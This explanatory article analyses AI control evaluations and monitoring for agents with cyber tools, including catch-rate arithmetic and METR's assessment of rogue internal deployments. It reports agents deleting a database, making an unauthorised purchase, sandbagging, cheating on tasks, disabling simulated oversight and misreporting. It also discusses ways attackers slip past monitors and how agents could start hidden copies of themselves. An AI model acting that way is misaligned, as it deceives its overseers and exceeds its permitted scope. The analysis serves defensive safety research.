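# What AI control evaluations imply for agents with real cyber tools

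## What a control evaluation measures and what it assumes

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI agent on the assumption that the agent is trying to cause harm, whether or not it really is. The testers have the agent attempt harmful actions in a test environment and usually report the percentage of harmful runs that the safeguards caught. The method belongs to a branch of AI safety research called AI control. Some agents now have tools that let them scan, break into and change real computer networks. For these agents, whether the percentage still means anything depends on what the testers counted and what they assumed.

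### An agent with a command line

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts contributed to, defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. The most general of those tools is the command line, a text window where a user types instructions to the operating system. A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program gives the model the task, runs the command the model writes, and returns the output so that the model can write the next one. One attempt at a task from start to finish is called a run, and may contain hundreds of commands. With these commands the agent can read and delete files, install software, log in to other machines with any password it finds, and list the open ports on every server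 it can reach.

An agent's command has to be judged by whether it is within scope, meaning the targets and actions the operators have authorised, because nothing in the command itself marks it as harmful. An administrator checking her own servers and an intruder looking for a way in can run the same network scan, and the instruction that copies a database to a backup machine can also copy it to a stranger's.

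Instructions and training have both failed to keep agents within their scope, even when the agents showed no sign of hostile intent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes two cases. An AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade changes to the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although it had been trained to ask for consent before taking an irreversible step. The Playbook classes both as "deviation", its term for small, easily contained harms, and reserves "loss of control" for much worse outcomes.

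Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nothing in its behaviour during training had shown that it was going to the spot rather than seeking the coin. Testing directly whether a model behaves well has become harder too, because models can now often detect that they are in a test. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), Singapore AISI's survey of research priorities in AI safety, gives this as a reason to trust the results less.

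So one might want safeguards that work even if training fails. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe such an arrangement at Google DeepMind. Training should produce a model that does not pursue harmful goals, and if it doesn't, monitoring and limits on access should still prevent severe harm. They take the idea for those limits from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Similarly, a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without suspecting any particular cashier.

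Developers also use this reasoning to justify releasing a model. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the blogger miclchen calls it a control argument. The developer argues that the model will not cause harm in the setting where it runs, rather than trying to prove that it cannot, which gets harder as models improve. According to miclchen, two sabotage risk reports by the AI company Anthropic rely heavily on such arguments. For each of nine pathways to catastrophic harm, the reports claim meaningful, though incomplete, assurance. The strength of a control argument depends on how well the monitoring works, which is why the measurements matter.

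### Propensity and affordance

Suppose two companies give the same model the same task, deleting log files more than a month old. At the first company, the agent's account can delete files only in the log folder. At the second, someone gave the agent the administrator's password to save time, so it could also wipe the customer database and the backups. The agent's propensity, which is how likely it is to misuse what it is able to do, is about the same at both companies because the model and task are the same. Its affordance, which is what it is able to do with its tools, credentials and network access, is much greater at the second.

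A developer can change a model's propensity through training, while the team that installs the agent decides its permissions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) concludes that, for agents that operate computers, careful training may not rescue a deployment with broad permissions. An account with narrow permissions also protects the database from a badly trained model.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar division when they discuss how people might lose control of AI systems. They separate a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and the environment in which people deploy it, including its access and permissions. They include both systems that already have the access to cause harm and systems that can gain it. The second case is a particular problem for cyber tools because an agent that is good at finding passwords and software flaws can expand its own access partway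 through a task. The narrow account in the log-file example, for instance, limits the agent only if nobody has left an administrator's key in a configuration file.

A control evaluation assumes that the model's propensity to misbehave is at or near its worst, and measures how well the safeguards work with the affordances the testers chose to grant the model. Most of the disagreement about what the results mean comes from combining that assumption with the testers' choice of affordances.

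### What the rates count

Most such tests centre on a monitor, which is a model, program or person that reviews the agent's actions and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. A red team of people or models plays the attacker. For tests of misuse by human users, Shah and colleagues would give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a tester. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. Both precautions make equal sense when the agent is the attacker.

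Two fractions describe how the monitor did:

- catch rate (or true-positive rate) = harmful items that the monitor flags ÷ all harmful items
- false-positive rate = harmless items that the monitor flags ÷ all harmless items

A monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate are each of little use without the other, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Many monitors give each item a suspicion score, and the operators choose the score that triggers an alarm. If they lower this threshold, both rates rise or stay the same. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are harmful.

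The "items" in a catch rate can be single actions or whole runs, and the two can give very different rates. Suppose a monitor flags 30 per cent of harmful actions, and an attack consists of five of them. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the monitor flags at least one action in the run is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a disguise that fools the monitor once may fool it every time. If it always does, the catch rate per run falls to 30 per cent.

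False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 200, and an ordinary run has 200 actions. If the errors are again independent, about 63 per cent of ordinary runs will set off at least one alarm. A company could truthfully publish a catch rate of 83 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent for this monitor. A reader who did not notice that the first figure is per run and the second is per action would think the monitor was excellent.

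An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. If the monitor flags 83 per cent of harmful runs, and a reviewer opens 90 per cent of those alarms, judges 90 per cent of the opened ones correctly, and stops the agent before the damage in 80 per cent of the remaining cases, the process stops about 54 per cent of attacks (0.83 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). A catch rate measured per run can also hide late alarms. If the monitor flags only the last of five harmful actions, the run still counts as a catch, even if the data was stolen at the second.

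Laboratory tests between 2024 and 2026 found that checks on agents using a command line reduced successful sabotage but made the agents somewhat less useful. The results depended heavily on how capable the monitor was, which fits Shah and colleagues' argument that supervision becomes harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens. The checks worked less well when the red team could adapt to them. Bengio and colleagues likewise call such safeguards imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to defeat them.

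Evaluators would like to predict how steeply performance rises with a better monitor or falls with a better attacker. METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, states in its *Progress Report* (2025) that one of its aims is scaling laws for automated monitors, meaning formulas for how their effectiveness changes. Without such a formula, the catch rate for one monitor and one agent is weak evidence of the catch rate for another pair.

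### Six common assumptions

Control tests commonly assume that the agent always attacks, that it acts alone, that the monitor sees accurate records, that the testers know the list of harms in advance, that a reviewer responds at once, and that the agent's tools reach only a test environment. Some tests drop one or more of these assumptions. Each assumption makes the measured rate either pessimistic, meaning real use is likely to go better than the test, or optimistic, meaning it is likely to go worse.

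The assumption that the agent always attacks is mainly pessimistic. An agent that oversteps by accident, as in the case of the deleted database, has no plan to hide what it did, and most runs of most agents presumably contain no attack. But the attacker in the test is only as good as the red team can make it. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. If a model holds back in a similar way while playing the attacker, the monitor looks better than it is. The test also misses agents that would wait for a good moment to attack, such as a night when the monitor is down, because the agent in the test has orders to attack in every run.

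The assumption that the agent acts alone is optimistic. One agent can find a password, another can use it and a third can move the files, and each of the three records may look ordinary by itself. Agents can also exchange messages, as they did in one of the 2026 intrusions. Singapore AISI compares the problem to self-driving cars, because a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may still be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Such failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory, so a good result for a single agent is weak evidence of how a group of agents will behave.

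Monitors work from records of the agent's commands, their output, and sometimes its chain of thought, which is the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Assuming these records are true is optimistic, especially for an agent with a command line, because an account with enough privileges can edit log files. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory cases in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A chain of thought can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. Singapore AISI cites models that gave a logical argument for an answer when they had really followed a hint, such as that the correct option was always B. Both reports add that training a model on a monitor's scores may make the monitor less reliable, because the model can learn to obscure its reasoning.

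Drawing up a list of harms in advance also makes the catch rate optimistic, partly because a harm missing from the list counts as neither caught nor missed. The rate therefore stays high however often that harm occurs. The available lists of severe harms are limited. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature, only 12 of them concrete. A complete list might be possible for a small test environment with few things to break, but not for a working company's network with its suppliers and customers attached.

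Another assumption is that the reviewer responds at once. The relevant measure is the time to containment, which runs from the first harmful action until somebody has stopped the agent and removed its access. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds will issue 120 of them while an alarm waits twenty minutes for a human, so a test that stops timing at the alarm underestimates this time. Reviewers also make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted labelling task, in which people were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Handing the review to another AI system removes the wait, but nobody has verified that the overseer is trustworthy, which Singapore AISI calls a core gap in the research.

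The last assumption is that the agent's tools reach only a test environment. Testers usually confine the agent to a sandbox, which restricts its ability to affect the outside world. For cyber work they may build a cyber range, a simulated network for practising and measuring attack or defence. This is sensible, but it makes the results optimistic for a network connected to other real systems, where a stray password may open an unmonitored machine. Bengio and colleagues concede that sandboxing is not always possible when a system has to act directly in the world, as an agent that repairs live servers does. Sandboxes can also leak information, which may let an agent work out that it is being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. It reported in April 2026 that, despite its initial countermeasures,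 the agent had identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

However, testers measuring a model's capabilities often switch off its cyber classifier, the filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests or outputs. Their results then overstate the risk from the version that ordinary customers use, so readers have to check which version a figure describes.

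### A cautious figure or a generous one

It is reasonable to call the measured rates conservative. The red team tries to get past the monitor in every run and may know exactly how it works. If the safeguards stop most of those attempts, they should do at least as well against an agent that usually does what its operators want and occasionally makes mistakes. A working company may also have defences that the test lacked, such as network records on machines that the agent cannot reach.

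The opposing argument is that a control evaluation tests an agent only within limits the testers set. They choose the machines, the harms and the permissions, and they keep the records safe. A real network has none of these limits unless somebody has built them there, and even a severe test doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle a threat it left out.

Both sides can be right about the same test, because it can overstate one part of the risk and understate another. Assuming a worst-case attacker exaggerates how often an attack will happen, which depends on the agent's propensity to attack. Testing in a bounded environment understates what an attack can reach and how long it can last, which depend on the agent's affordances and the speed of the response. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. An agent that almost never misbehaves may be far safer in ordinary use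 than its test result suggests, but if it does misbehave while it has a working administrator password, it may do far more damage than the test result suggests.

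## How many attacks a given catch rate lets through

If a monitor catches 97 per cent of attacks, 3 per cent get past it. The number of attacks that get through and the damage attacks do also depend on how often agents attack, how many false alarms reviewers have to work through, how many times an attacker can try, and how soon somebody stops an attack after an alarm. Corporate security teams have faced the same problem with human intruders for decades, and researchers have recently measured how well AI systems do part of those teams' work.

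### A test on security alerts

A security operations centre is the team that watches a company's network. Its software raises more alerts than the staff can investigate, so somebody first has to decide which to dismiss and which to pass on. This is called triage. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent does it. They work for Amazon Web Services and tested their own agent, so nobody independent has checked the results.

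The researchers took 129 incident patterns from Amazon's anonymised security records and replayed them in cloud accounts set up for the purpose. A language model then produced variations with different names, regions and timings, and engineers rejected about 15 per cent of these, mostly because they were unrealistic or included too little evidence. This left 794 cases, of which 475 contained a real attack. The other 319 were harmless events that looked suspicious, such as an administrator's routine work or a storage folder that its owner had made public on purpose.

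The agent missed 14 of the 475 real attacks and treated 85 of the 319 false alarms as real. Its catch rate was therefore 97.1 per cent and its false-positive rate 26.6 per cent. (The breakdown by type of attack implies about 100 false alarms rather than 85, which would make the second figure 31 per cent.)

Begimher and colleagues estimate that second-line human analysts catch 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. The agent dismissed 73.4 per cent, so it did about as well as the analysts on false alarms and better on attacks. But the human figures come from the records of working security teams, who were short of time and information, not from the same 794 cases. They may also overstate the share of attacks that analysts catch, since an attack that nobody noticed can't count as a miss.

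*SIR-Bench* measures the triage of security alerts, not sabotage by AI agents. Nobody in the test tried to deceive the triage agent, whereas a control evaluation assumes that an attacker will. This section uses the two rates only as realistic numbers for the calculation.

Other alerts and other agents give very different rates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five common designs of AI agent triaged 1,247 of the alerts produced by replaying four days of recorded network activity, which included an attack. The best of the five missed 40.4 per cent of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2 per cent. The researchers' own design, using the same underlying model, missed only 3.1 per cent, but they had developed it from the other five's failures on those same alerts. Nearly all the attack alerts came from an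 intruder scanning a web server for weaknesses, so the test provides little evidence about theft or sabotage.

### How many of the alarms are real

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a UK government cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. Suppose the same share of 10,000 agent runs is harmful, and all the runs pass through a monitor with the two *SIR-Bench* rates. The monitor flags 796 of the 820 harmful runs and misses 24. It also flags 2,442 of the 9,180 harmless runs, so only about one in four of its 3,238 alarms is real.

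The general formula, with *c* for the catch rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, is:

share of alarms that are real = (*c* × *b*) ÷ (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all runs that are harmful and flagged by the monitor. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but still flagged.

A base rate of 8.2 per cent is probably far too high for ordinary work, since the testers gave the agents open internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the formula puts the share of alarms that are real attacks at (0.971 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.971 × 0.0001 + 0.266 × 0.9999), or about 0.04 per cent. Reviewers would have to check about 2,700 alarms to find one real attack.

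For a million runs, the same monitor would produce these numbers:

| Share of runs that are harmful | Harmful runs missed | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.8% (the mix in *SIR-Bench*) | 17,300 | 688,000 | 84% |
| 8.2% | 2,400 | 324,000 | 25% |
| 1% | 290 | 273,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 3 | 266,000 | 0.04% |

As attacks become rarer, the monitor misses fewer of them, but it still raises alarms on at least about a quarter of all runs. The monitor looks good on the *SIR-Bench* cases partly because most of them are attacks. Begimher and colleagues say that the proportion of false alarms among these cases is close to what security teams see in practice. Tsegai and colleagues, however, describe analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Attacks would presumably be even rarer for a monitor that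 reads every run of every agent, with no other detector filtering the runs first.

Axelsson first set out this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined an office with a few dozen computers that write a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. A detector that flags all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 would be right in two thirds of its alarms. If it caught only 70 per cent of the intrusion records, it would still be right in 58 per cent of its alarms. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, at most about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and he doubted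 that the systems of the time could reach a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions.

His figure of one in 100,000 is for log records, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that judges whole runs. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 97.1 per cent of harmful runs, at least half its alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags no more than about one in 10,300 harmless runs. The agent in *SIR-Bench* wrongly flagged more than one in four harmless cases.

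Begimher and colleagues count a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but causes no direct harm. This is fair for a single alarm, but when there are thousands, staff either run out of time or stop taking them seriously. Axelsson expected a security officer to quickly learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong. As a precedent, he cites a 1940s US Marine Corps sabotage manual that advises getting round electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones.

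### Alarms from ordinary agent work

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested four types of security sensor that a company running agents on its own machines might already have. They used 60 ordinary runs in which agents did coding, research, operations and general office tasks. None of the runs contained an attack, so every alarm was false.

- AIDE, which compares files before and after a run, flagged 32 of the 60.
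- Falco, which applies rules to the requests that programs make to the operating system, flagged 21 of the 60.
- STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of those requests, flagged 58 of the 60.
- UNICORN, which builds a map of which program touched which file, could assess only 47 of the runs and flagged 35.

Chen and colleagues wrote their own AIDE and Falco rules to watch the files where an agent keeps its memory, instructions and settings, so the counts do not show how a standard installation would perform. Both tools raised alarms only when the agent changed one of those files, which it did in 32 runs as a normal part of its work. STIDE also flagged 26 of the 28 runs in which the agent changed none of them. The 60 runs came from 20 tasks run three times each, so the counts are less certain than they look.

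Chen and colleagues could use the sensor records to trace each change they checked to the agent and file involved, but the same record fitted both an authorised change and a malicious one, which is the problem of scope again. Some narrower detectors, which looked only at the size and timing of file changes, flagged between 3 and 10 of the 60 ordinary runs, but they could assess only 23 of the study's 55 attacks.

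### Twenty attempts

Even a very good monitor will probably miss something if the attacker can keep trying. If it catches each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.97 and *n* = 20, this is about 46 per cent. After 23 attempts, a miss is more likely than not. To keep the chance of a miss in 20 attempts at 5 per cent, the monitor would have to catch about 99.7 per cent of attempts.

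An attempt here means a complete attack that would succeed if the monitor missed it, not one of several actions within an attack. If the operators shut the agent down for good after the first catch, it never gets twenty attempts. The formula fits better when they restart the agent after each catch, or when many copies work on the same task.

An attacker can also choose methods that are caught less often. In *SIR-Bench* the catch rate was 99.3 per cent for password guessing and 94.0 per cent for attacks that exploit badly configured systems. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one miss would be 13 per cent for password guessing and 71 per cent for attacks on badly configured systems. The average catch rate of 97.1 per cent applies to an attacker who uses the same mixture of methods as the test.

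The attempts also may not be independent. A monitor might always catch 97 kinds of attack out of 100 and never catch the other three. An agent that picks one kind at random and repeats it twenty times would then have a 3 per cent chance of succeeding every time, and would otherwise fail every time. With independent attempts, it would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but would be very unlikely to succeed all twenty times. If the agent can see which attempts work and pass that information on, later attempts can use only the kinds that the monitor never catches.

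### From the alarm to a decision

If the monitor flags 90 per cent of attacks, and the reviewers open 80 per cent of those alarms and judge 90 per cent of the opened ones correctly, they recognise about 65 per cent of the attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flagged every attack would raise this only to 72 per cent, while opening every alarm would raise it to 81 per cent.

The share of alarms that reviewers can open depends on how many there are. In the earlier example, 10,000 runs produced 3,238 alarms. If reviewers have time for 1,000 of them and choose at random, they open 31 per cent, so they see only about 30 per cent of the attacks even with a monitor whose catch rate is 97.1 per cent. They would do better to start with the highest suspicion scores, provided that real attacks tend to score highest, but well-disguised attacks may not.

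Investigating an alarm also takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 229 questions about 25 security incidents. The best performer, the 2025 model Claude-4.5-Sonnet, answered about 82 per cent of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 8 incidents. Had its mistakes been independent, it would have been expected to get every question right in just four or five. Its mistakes tended to fall in the same incidents, partly because some questions depended on the answers to earlier ones.

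### Errors that come together

When every step in a chain has to succeed, failures that fall on the same attacks do relatively little damage, because one failure is enough to miss an attack anyway. Shared failures matter more when a second monitor is there to catch what the first one misses. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 10 per cent get past both, and the second monitor catches nothing extra.

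Real monitors probably fall in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten language-model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. Together the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same figure: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By that formula, adding more judges could never provide more information than about five independent ones. If the errors of the two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of attacks had a correlation of 0.21, about 2.9 per cent of attacks would get past both, compared with 1 per cent if the errors were independent.

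Buying the second monitor from another company may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same developer, but also if they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors were more strongly correlated among the accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of automated judge err on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gains little. None of these studies tested monitors on agents with cyber tools, where the correlation could be lower, for instance if one monitor reads the chain of thought and another watches only network traffic.

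The triage tests in Tsegai and colleagues' study give one example of how a shared error arises. When an agent searched the logs for activity related to an alert and found nothing, four of the five common designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of the alerts that were really part of the attack. An empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. An intruder who left few traces in the usual places would probably get past all four designs.

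Asking an agent to check its own work made things worse. One self-review design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but spoiled 132. The agents often just reread the evidence they already had and reversed their decisions. In the researchers' own design, a separate agent challenged the decision, and a third judged the dispute and could ask for more evidence. The judge corrected 31 wrong decisions without spoiling a right one. A second review seems most useful when the reviewer starts afresh and can look for new evidence, which is a reason to give human reviewers the full record of a run as well as the monitor's summary.

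### Damage before the stop

Since a catch rate ignores the damage done before the alarm, a better measure of what the safeguards achieve is the expected harm:

expected harm = number of attacks × [(1 − *s*) × *H* + *s* × *h*]

Here *s* is the share of attacks that somebody stops, *H* is the average harm from an attack that nobody stops, and *h* is the average harm that a stopped attack does before containment. Because *s* depends on the whole chain, including the reviewers, it is usually lower than the monitor's catch rate.

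In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, each costs £100,000 if missed and £10,000 if stopped. If the safeguards stop 97, the three missed attacks cost £300,000 and the 97 stopped ones cost £970,000, a total of £1.27 million. Stopping 99 would reduce the total to £1.09 million. Halving the damage done before containment instead would reduce it to £785,000. At a 97 per cent catch rate, stopped attacks account for most of the harm whenever each does more than about 3 per cent of the damage of a missed one. At the review chain's 65 per cent catch rate, the total is £4.15 million, mostly from missed attacks, so it makes sense to improve the chain first.

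Unsanctioned activity can go on for much longer before an alert than after it. In the UK test, the activity began on 25 July and the first alert came on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Measuring the response time from the alert would have made the response look excellent, but would have left out the first three days or so of activity.

The two averages in the formula also hide when harm occurs and which attacks get through. Harm builds up unevenly. An agent that copies a password database in its first minute has done most of the damage by then, so responding faster after that saves little. Limiting what the agent can reach would help more in such a case. Missed attacks are also probably not typical. If the agents best at avoiding the monitor are also the best at breaking into networks, *H* for the attacks that get through will be higher than the average over all attacks.

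## METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies

The calculations so far assume that every run passes through the monitor. In a company, some agents may run unmonitored, and staff may not know which ones. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to assess the resulting risk for whole companies rather than for one model at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report, published in May, covers the agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

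### What the companies showed METR

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also tested the models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

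METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. But the companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They saw a draft a week before publication, and their comments led to minor edits.

These terms were better than in METR's earlier work with developers, but METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any company, including one with embarrassing results, could have withdrawn without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons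 between the companies, explaining that it depends on good working relationships with them. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models.

METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, argues that the US Congress should make these assessments compulsory, partly because companies can leave a voluntary scheme without telling anyone. The redactions probably limit what readers can learn about a particular company more than they weaken the general finding, which applies to all four.

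### Small and robust rogue deployments

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test a program, and the agent starts three copies of itself on another server without her knowledge, which keep working after she goes home. The copies would be a rogue deployment even if they only finished the test, and the danger is what else they could do while nobody knows they exist.

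METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small deployment of this kind, but could not have made it highly robust. METR uses "robust" to mean able to survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. It also judged that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation.

METR organizes its argument like a criminal case, around means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, given its skill and affordances. Motive is its propensity to attempt them. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. METR tried to estimate all three, whereas a control evaluation assumes motive and measures opportunity.

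### Means

Agents did best on tasks where they could easily check their own progress, such as rewriting an existing program, looking for security flaws or making code run faster. METR found that on such work they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, made no money in any of its four runs when given four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible.

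An agent with cyber tools can try hundreds of variations on a piece of attack code and keep the one that works, but it cannot learn to hide by trial and error, because the first mistake may trigger an investigation.

But a small deployment needs little stealth. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could obtain roughly as much computing power as its user had access to, set up machines to run agents, and hide them from casual oversight. Agents often had permissions similar to those of employees, and Secure AI Now reports that METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of their actions. At Anthropic and OpenAI, however, two people had to approve access to a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, so an agent with one engineer's permissions could not simply copy the weights.

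### Motive

METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their scope to finish the task or make it look finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

80,000 Hours describes a case that shows how this could lead to a rogue deployment. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account for accessing it had no credit left. Claude noted that the scoring program checked only the answers, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent that ran short of computing power could similarly take some from its employer to finish its task.

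Secure AI Now reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. METR treats this figure as a minimum. It covers only runs that appeared to succeed on tasks that take people hours. If 50 of 100 runs appear to succeed and eight of those involved cheating, the figure is 16 per cent, but agents cheated successfully in only 8 per cent of all runs. They may also have tried to cheat and failed in an unknown number of the other runs.

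The cheating rate also varies widely with the task. After METR made one programming task harder, Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat on it about 80 per cent of the time. Developers publish much lower rates, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to a sharp rise in cheating when tasks are very difficult or impossible. A company therefore can't apply the rate it measured on routine coding to an agent that has spent two days failing to break into a test server.

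### The 44 incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue that METR compiled for the assessment and continues to update, lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond its scope. Twenty-five cases involved both, though some summaries mistakenly give about 25 as the number that involved deception. In five cases, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. Secure AI Now describes one case in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to its task, then widened its stated margin of error so that its own answer would not look suspiciously precise.

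The catalogue is a collection of interesting cases, not a representative sample:

| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Participating companies, anonymously | 2 |

METR chose the first 18 from more than 100 solutions in which it had found cheating. Anthropic may have a large share only because it published more detail than the other companies. The severity scores are also not fully independent, because METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within each severity level, and seven of the incidents involved that model.

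No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it. However, an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

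### Opportunity

METR concluded that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems. It based this conclusion on information about how the models work and on tests of their performance without written reasoning. A monitor that reads their chain of thought therefore has a good chance of detecting a plan before the agent carries it out. The companies also stated that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. Such training would have made the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

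The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher tested Anthropic's internal monitors and found weaknesses, but METR judged that these would have been very hard for the models of the time to exploit.

To set up a robust deployment, the agents would have had to evade much more than one monitor. According to 80,000 Hours, they would have to, among other things, keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, keep their passwords working, create backups, and communicate without leaving suspicious traces. Billing records, cloud logs and network monitoring could each expose them. If somebody investigated, all these records would have to be consistent with each other.

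Each extra step makes the agent more likely to be discovered. If every step independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the agent, a five-step operation is discovered about 41 per cent of the time and a 30-step operation about 96 per cent. Even fairly poor detection can therefore stop a long operation, provided that the detectors don't all miss the same things.

But METR's reassuring conclusion applies to a company that is already investigating or trying hard to shut the deployment down, which requires someone to have noticed an alarm or a strange bill. It does not establish how long a small deployment could last before anyone looked for it, or what agents with cyber tools could steal in that time.

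### Coverage and catch rate

Monitoring coverage is the share of activity that a monitor sees, and the catch rate is the share of misbehaviour it detects within that activity. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups. This figure concerns coverage, not the catch rate. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of METR's findings, describes it as the share that "evades" the monitors, which makes it sound as if OpenAI caught 99.9 per cent of misbehaviour.

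To find the share of harmful runs that a company flags, one has to multiply:

share of harmful runs flagged = share of harmful runs the monitor sees × catch rate among those it sees

For example:

| Harmful runs the monitor sees | Catch rate among those | All harmful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 80% | 79.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 97% | 48.5% |

In the last two rows, a much better monitor achieves little because half the harmful runs never reach it.

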